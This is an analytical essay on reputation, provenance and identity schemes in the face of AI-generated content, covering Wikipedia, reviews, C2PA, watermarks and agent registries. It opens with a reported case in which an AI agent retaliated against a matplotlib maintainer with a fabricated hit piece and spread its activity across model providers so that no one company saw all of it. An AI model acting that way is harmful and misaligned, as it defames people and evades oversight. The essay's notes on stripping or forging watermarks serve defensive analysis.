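People who enforce a rule can become targets. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand the changes. In February 2026, an account run by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request.

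The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the agent had chosen an issue labelled "Good first issue". Projects use such labels to give beginners a manageable task to learn on, hoping that some will stay.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh describes the post in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent had researched his contributions and personal information, accused him of hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

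The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. In a statement quoted in a later post on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent mentioned comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it was doing. It ran for six days after the attack.

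Nobody can confirm the operator's story from the statement alone, and the operator had an obvious reason to blame the agent. Willison thinks an agent could have done this by itself but notes that prompting one to do it would also be trivial. According to Slashdot, Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5% and argues that the degree of autonomy hardly matters to potential victims. That is right about the harm to the target's reputation, but autonomy matters more for prevention, because a rule requiring operators to review what their agents publish would stop a careless operator but not a malicious one.

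A well-researched public accusation used to take hours to write and usually put its author's reputation at risk. This one took the operator almost no time, and the operator stayed anonymous. Such retaliation can burden a maintainer even when the refusal was justified. Suppose closing a request saves a maintainer 20 minutes and dealing with an attack takes ten hours. If one refusal in 30 provokes an attack, maintainers lose as much time to attacks as they save by refusing.

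Readers who tried to check the story could also run into other fabrications. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article about the case because it contained quotes that an AI had made up. The site's reputation gave those quotes more credibility than the agent's blog had. A single case can't show how often agents attack people, but it shows that a maintainer's reputation can suffer because of a rule the whole project adopted. A project could reduce this risk by closing such requests in its own name instead of an individual's.

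### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Encyclopedias and advice forums have to judge text, which they can't run and test like a program. On Wikipedia, a fluent article with footnotes used to suggest that its author had found sources and read them. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. The rule applies only to pages with signs that nobody reviewed them, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist.

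The rule doesn't rely on guesses about writing style, and a second person can check the evidence in a few minutes, but it catches only careless use. As models get better at citing real works, an editor has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim, which takes nearly as long as writing the passage properly.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set two AI-text detectors to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of new English articles, which suggests that at least 4% were AI-written. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were promotional. These figures are now old, and they don't include AI text that the detectors missed.

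Detectors are much less suitable for judging individuals, for the same reason that fallible juries are. If 5% of answers on a forum are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, more than half of the answers it flags will have been written by people.

In 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow restricted moderators' power to suspend people for suspected AI answers, arguing that moderators were punishing honest users. Many moderators went on strike over the restriction that June, and in August the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use. The site's ban on AI answers stayed in force throughout.

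After the ban, answers got longer and participation fell, but chatbots were also giving people less reason to visit the site, so neither change shows what the ban achieved.

### Product reviews

Before language models, a seller who wanted 100 fake product reviews had to write them or pay other people to, and readers could sometimes spot the repeated phrases. A model can now write all 100 in different styles within minutes.

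The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, 11% of those submitted, according to company figures reported in Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Automated systems made 91% of the removals, and more than 200 specialists handled complex cases. Trustpilot also displayed 10,338 warnings on the profiles of businesses that persistently broke its rules, 20% more than in 2024.

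These figures can't tell a shopper how many fakes remain. The removals imply about 71 million submissions in total. Assuming that every removed review was fake, the same 7.8 million removals fit very different situations:

| Share of fakes that Trustpilot catches | Fakes that stay on the site | Share of published reviews that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.95 million | 3% |
| 50% | 7.8 million | 12% |
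| 25% | 23.4 million | 37% |

An increase in removals could likewise mean either more fraud or better detection. An outside auditor could learn more by taking a random sample of published reviews and asking the businesses for proof of purchase, although a business that had bought fake reviews might forge the proof.

Governments have responded by making businesses responsible for the reviews they publish. Since April 2025, UK law has required any business that publishes customer reviews, including ordinary shops, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove reviews that are fake or conceal a commercial incentive. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, since October 2024.

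Such laws can penalize people whom a platform can't punish effectively. A seller can replace a banned account in minutes, but a registered company with assets can't avoid a fine so easily. The laws have less force against an anonymous review seller abroad. Platforms can be liable too. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million after findings about whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

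Fake reviews may also mislead people who never visit a review site. A study for Trustpilot of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. In a separate survey of 504 UK consumers, 88% of those who use AI to research purchases said they would trust an AI summary based on independent review platforms. Trustpilot has a commercial interest in both results, and Business Quarter notes that they don't establish any effect on sales. A reader of such a summary usually can't tell if half the praise came from accounts opened in the same week, so the AI system has to check the reviewers' records before it repeats what they wrote.

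## Proposals for proving who made what: provenance and identity schemes

Bought stars, invented reviews and throwaway accounts work because readers can't check who is behind them. Engineers have proposed ways to attach proof of origin to files, people's accounts and AI agents. Such proof could help meet conditions that the reputation models assume, such as one account per person. It can't show that an answer is correct, so some designs add deposits and repeat checks of the work.

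### Signed records of a file's history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the best-known format for provenance records. It calls them Content Credentials. They should tell a reader who created a file, whether AI was involved and whether anybody edited it afterwards, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). In outline, the system works in four steps:

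1. A camera or program writes down claims about the file, such as the device, the edits and any use of AI.
2. It adds a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
3. It signs the claims and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company or another signer.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and the certificate.

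Suppose a photographer signs a picture of a flooded street and somebody later paints in a shark. The hash no longer matches, so the check fails. But if the photographer takes and signs a picture of a screen showing an AI image, the signature is valid. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature certifies only that a specific key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A record can therefore pass every check even if it attributes an AI-made picture to a human.

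In reputation models, observers may misjudge an action, but they nearly always know who performed it. Signatures could provide that knowledge on a real platform, where an impersonator can otherwise ruin an honest person's name. At present, though, many certificates identify a software company instead of a person, so a forum couldn't use them to build an individual's reputation. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey by a standards body for the news media, had found records on 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) by July 2026. OpenAI had signed six of them, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two.

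So few files have a provenance record that a missing one means almost nothing. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads also remove the record, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, the format can cover text as well as pictures, but pasting a paragraph from a signed document into a forum's text box loses the signature.

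*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA and describes serious flaws in its checks. After somebody showed how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. Attackers can also replace the date on a record without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. This matters if two contributors each say they solved a problem first. Some honest records also stop passing the checks. An unaltered file from a pilot run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later.

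Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Most of the flaws look fixable, and version 2.3 of the specification incorporates some of their suggestions. But even if all the flaws were fixed, proving where content came from wouldn't prove that it is true.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic now marks the text of its new Claude models with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would suit a sentence equally well, the model uses a secret key to choose among them. Anyone with the detector key can test whether a text contains more words selected by the key than chance would produce, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic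 Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works, Flags Its Limitations*.

In a simplified version, the key favours half of the possible words at each step, and the model picks a favoured word 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 words, that gives about 120 favoured words instead of 100. Unmarked text reaches 120 by chance about three times in 1,000. In 50 words, the mark gives about 30 favoured words instead of 25, and unmarked text reaches 30 about one time in ten. Short answers therefore give the detector too little evidence. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the experts who drafted the EU's rules settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words.

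Rewriting weakens the watermark. If somebody replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to 110, which unmarked text reaches about 9% of the time. Raschka notes in *Claude Text Watermarking* that a model without a watermark could do the rewriting, though replacing so many words might make the text worse. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark off.

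People can forge watermarks as well as remove them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that after a successful forgery, the detector finds a valid mark that belongs to other content. A cheat could use this to make an honest writer's work look machine-made. Access to a detector helps an attacker work out how the mark is made, which is a reason to restrict access. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, according to its *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*. A volunteer-run programming forum may not qualify, so it may be unable to check its own posts for these marks.

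Even a perfect detector would be a poor basis for judging contributors. Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a person or a conversation, so it can't connect two accounts with the same operator, and it can't show whether anyone checked the work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could acquire the mark if Claude only tidied or translated it. A forum that marked down watermarked answers would penalise a programmer who spent 20 minutes testing a fix and then had Claude correct the English, but would miss a cheat who used an unmarked model.

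### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

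Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption sensibly depends on whether anyone checked the work, but readers cannot confirm that a review took place.

EU law does little about undisclosed AI answers on forums. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts an unchecked AI answer about Python in their spare time probably has no duty to disclose it. Platforms that only host such content aren't responsible either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks that identify it as AI-generated.

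Platforms that voluntarily label AI-generated content do so inconsistently. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram one in seven (15 of 105). One reason is that the companies store the information differently. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram apparently read one kind of label and LinkedIn another, so each missed content the other could recognise.

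Legal duties haven't yet fixed this. California's law took effect on the same day as the EU's and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. The California law's duties for large platforms and device makers will follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). After both laws took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of the 13 providers it examined had no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator. The EU's requirement for detectors to work together starts on 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

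### One account per person

A provenance record doesn't stop one person from running 50 accounts, because each account can sign its own posts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows an account belongs to a real person without revealing which person. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and websites can't use it to link someone's accounts across the internet.

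A typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that the applicant is a person and hasn't already enrolled. It might use identity documents or an iris scan.
2. The person's phone stores a secret that the issuer has certified.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to make a pseudonym. It then proves mathematically that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym, without revealing which one.
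4. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that forum, so the forum can refuse a second account and keep a ban in force. Another site sees a different pseudonym and can't match the two.

This would provide the single lasting identity that stern judging and simple standing require. It would also make plain vote totals much safer, because the proof that false identities can defeat them assumes that an attacker can add accounts. The pseudonym is close to what Friedman and Resnick recommended in 2001.

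However, people can sell or rent out their credentials. In the Community Notes example, 30 extra raters were enough to block a note. If credentials rented for $20 each, that would cost an attacker $600. The forum can ban a rented credential, but the credential's owner loses nothing if they never use the forum. The owner could also rent the same credential to a different cheat on every other site, because the privacy that protects honest users also stops sites from linking a seller's pseudonyms.

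Issuers also have to replace stolen credentials. If the replacement produces new pseudonyms, anyone with a bad record can falsely report a theft and start again. If it produces the old ones, the victim may be stuck with a reputation the thief ruined. The issuer could limit how often people get replacements, but this would penalize someone whose phone really is stolen twice.

The credential also can't show who wrote a post, because its owner may let a language model write every answer and cast every vote. It limits how many accounts one person can run, but not how much each account can produce.

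### Tying an agent to its owner

An AI agent has no official identity document and can run as thousands of copies, so its identifier has to lead to whoever is responsible for it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, the address where it offers its service, its model or software version, its authority to spend money, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past conduct, rather than rely on a name or payment address alone.

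When an agent is started for one pull request and then shut down, a bad mark can still hurt its accountable owner. If the MJ Rathbun agent had had a verified owner, matplotlib would have had someone to hold responsible for the agent's attack.

The model version matters because an agent's record of good work may not predict how it will behave with a different model. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for identifying agents on blockchains, an AI developer objected that the identifier doesn't include the language model the agent uses. An owner could earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Resetting the record at every update would prevent this, but it would penalise owners for improving their agents. A platform could keep the old record visible and check the agent's work more often for a while after each change.

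### The ERC-8004 registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could deal with each other without prior trust. It has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number that leads to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings of agents.
- The validation registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

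The agent's number is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. This is convenient when a business changes owners, but it also lets a cheat buy an agent along with its good ratings.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every identity and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found no working validation registry.

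| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
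| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts could be traced to the same original source of funds. That alone doesn't prove one party controls them, since unrelated people can receive their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups of these accounts also reviewed long lists of agents and reused the same scores and tags, which looks much more like automation than honest reviewing.

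The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, with almost no limit on the size of a rating. To move an agent's average from *m* to *t* when it already has *n* ratings, a cheat needs one rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but if an agent had 20 ratings averaging 80, 20 perfect scores would still raise its average to 90, at a total cost of about five cents on Base.

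An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* anticipated some of this. It said that fake accounts could still inflate reputations, even though an agent had to authorise each client that wanted to rate it. A dishonest agent could authorise its own fake accounts and refuse anyone likely to complain. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied had dropped the authorisation requirement and only stopped an agent's registered owner or operators from rating it, which an owner can get around with a new account.

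The registry's designers left other services to decide which reviewers deserve trust. Everyone can see the same ratings, but two readers who trust different reviewers will get different scores for the same agent. The registry therefore doesn't provide the shared verdict on each agent that stern judging needs.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating rather than the average, limiting how much each reviewer or group of linked accounts can contribute, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. The median would make one extreme rating harmless. Evidence of payment is weaker protection, because a cheat can pay their own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fee.

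### Deposits and repeat checks

A deposit required before work begins gives even a cheat with many spare accounts something to lose. If a check finds the work faulty, the contributor loses the deposit and can't recover it by opening a new account.

Let *a* be the share of answers that somebody checks, *p* the chance that an answer fails the check if its author didn't test it, and *e* the chance that it fails even though its author did. Testing takes *c*. Honest testing is the better choice when the deposit is larger than

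*c* / [*a*(*p* − *e*)].

In the running example, *c* is 20 minutes. If the forum checks one answer in ten, and half of the untested answers and 5% of the tested ones fail, the deposit must be worth more than 444 minutes of the contributor's time. Better models raise this figure. If only 10% of untested answers and 1% of tested ones fail, it rises to about 2,220 minutes, because most untested answers would pass a check. The community also gains less from testing in that case, so it may be sensible to accept some untested answers.

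Deposits work only if validators can reliably check contributions. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that if a validator runs an AI agent again, the output will never match the original. Honest contributors would then lose their deposits if validators compared outputs. Validators can avoid this by testing the result itself, for example by running the submitted code, but there is no such test for an essay or a medical opinion.

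Some proposed checks establish how an answer was produced. Secure hardware can certify that a particular program ran, and a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an output. These checks would catch an owner who secretly switched to a cheaper model, but they would not catch wrong answers from a certified model.

Another proposal in the *ERC-8004* thread has the client deposit the payment in advance. The agent receives it after a group of voters approves the work, a trusted third party repeats the work, or secure hardware certifies it. The payment could also go through after a set time unless the client objects. This saves a lot of checking, but it works only if clients notice errors before the time runs out, so advice that fails six months later would still be paid for.

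Someone also has to check the validators. One developer in the *ERC-8004* thread describes a system that records each verdict in both the validation and reputation registries. If a verdict is wrong, the same error will look like two independent pieces of evidence to a reader who consults both.

### One dishonest agent against all the schemes

Suppose the forum combines these schemes. Contributors sign their posts, every agent's identifier links to its owner's personhood credential, and each person gets one vote. The forum requires a deposit worth 500 minutes and checks one answer in ten. Half of untested answers and 5% of tested ones would fail if checked.

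X runs an AI agent on this forum to earn trust for a software package that X sells. When the agent posts an untested answer, X saves 20 minutes but loses an average of 25 from the deposit. Testing the answer would cost X 20 minutes plus an average of 2.5 from the occasional mistaken verdict. Honest work is now slightly better for X, so X looks for another way to cheat:

| What X tries | What gets in the way | What X can still do |
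|---|---|---|
| Post under a respected contributor's name | Signatures | Steal that person's key |
| Pass off AI text as human work | Watermarks, sometimes | Use an unmarked model or rewrite the text |
| Abandon the agent after a ban and start another | An identifier tied to X's credential | Rent somebody else's credential |
| Open 50 accounts to upvote the agent | Personhood credentials | Pay 50 people to vote |
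| Switch to a cheaper model after earning a good record | A certified model version | Use the good model carelessly |
| Publish a signed but invented test result | Repeating the test | Invent results that are too expensive to repeat |
| Exchange praise with five real friends | Nothing | Continue |

Exchanging praise gets past every scheme because the people, accounts and signatures are all genuine. The forum would need a rating system that limits collusion, such as bridging. X could also have the agent answer honestly for months and then recommend the package in a thread where it has a hidden flaw. The signature would help investigators trace the recommendation afterwards, and the ban would last, but neither would protect the first people who installed the package.

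The combination makes fraud more expensive and forces X to involve other people, any of whom might reveal it. That could matter more than any single technical barrier. But nobody has tested such a combination on a working forum, and the measurements of ERC-8004 show that actual use can fall far short of a design.

### Privacy, newcomers and power

A record of where and when somebody took a photograph can put the photographer in danger. C2PA therefore lets devices leave some information, such as location, outside the protected part of a file so that people can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues used this gap to insert a false location into a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed it without a warning. To protect privacy, C2PA also made checks for revoked certificates optional. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA could have protected privacy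 in both cases without sacrificing security, because additional signatures would let people remove information safely and published lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than the method C2PA permits.

Anonymity is hard to reconcile with accountability. An engineer who exposes a dangerous fault in an employer's software may need an untraceable pseudonym. Personhood credentials offer this in principle, but writing style and posting times can still reveal who someone is. If readers come to distrust everyone without a credential, people may also have to get one in practice. Agent identifiers conflict with anonymity more directly because their purpose is to reveal an agent's owner. A trusted third party could keep the owner's name secret until a court or an agreed panel asks for it, but its list of owners would be a tempting target.

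These schemes can make it harder for newcomers to join. A deposit of 500 minutes is more than eight hours' worth of work, which a student may not have, though a company will hardly notice it. People without identity documents or a suitable phone may be unable to get a personhood credential. But a credential could also spare newcomers some of the distrust they now face. If a ban follows the person, the forum no longer needs a waiting period and can help newcomers immediately. It could also waive their deposits and instead check all of their first few answers, which would take 20 minutes per answer.

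I think the objection about power is the hardest to answer. Whoever issues credentials, or decides which certificates count, could shut a person out of every site that relies on them. Having several issuers limits that power, but it also lets a person collect a credential from each. With three issuers, a dishonest 4.3% of people could hold 12% of the accounts if everyone else had one each. In the simulations of Community Notes, bad raters could overwhelm the filter when they made up only about 12% of raters. ERC-8004 has no central issuer, and most of its reviewers appear to be fake.
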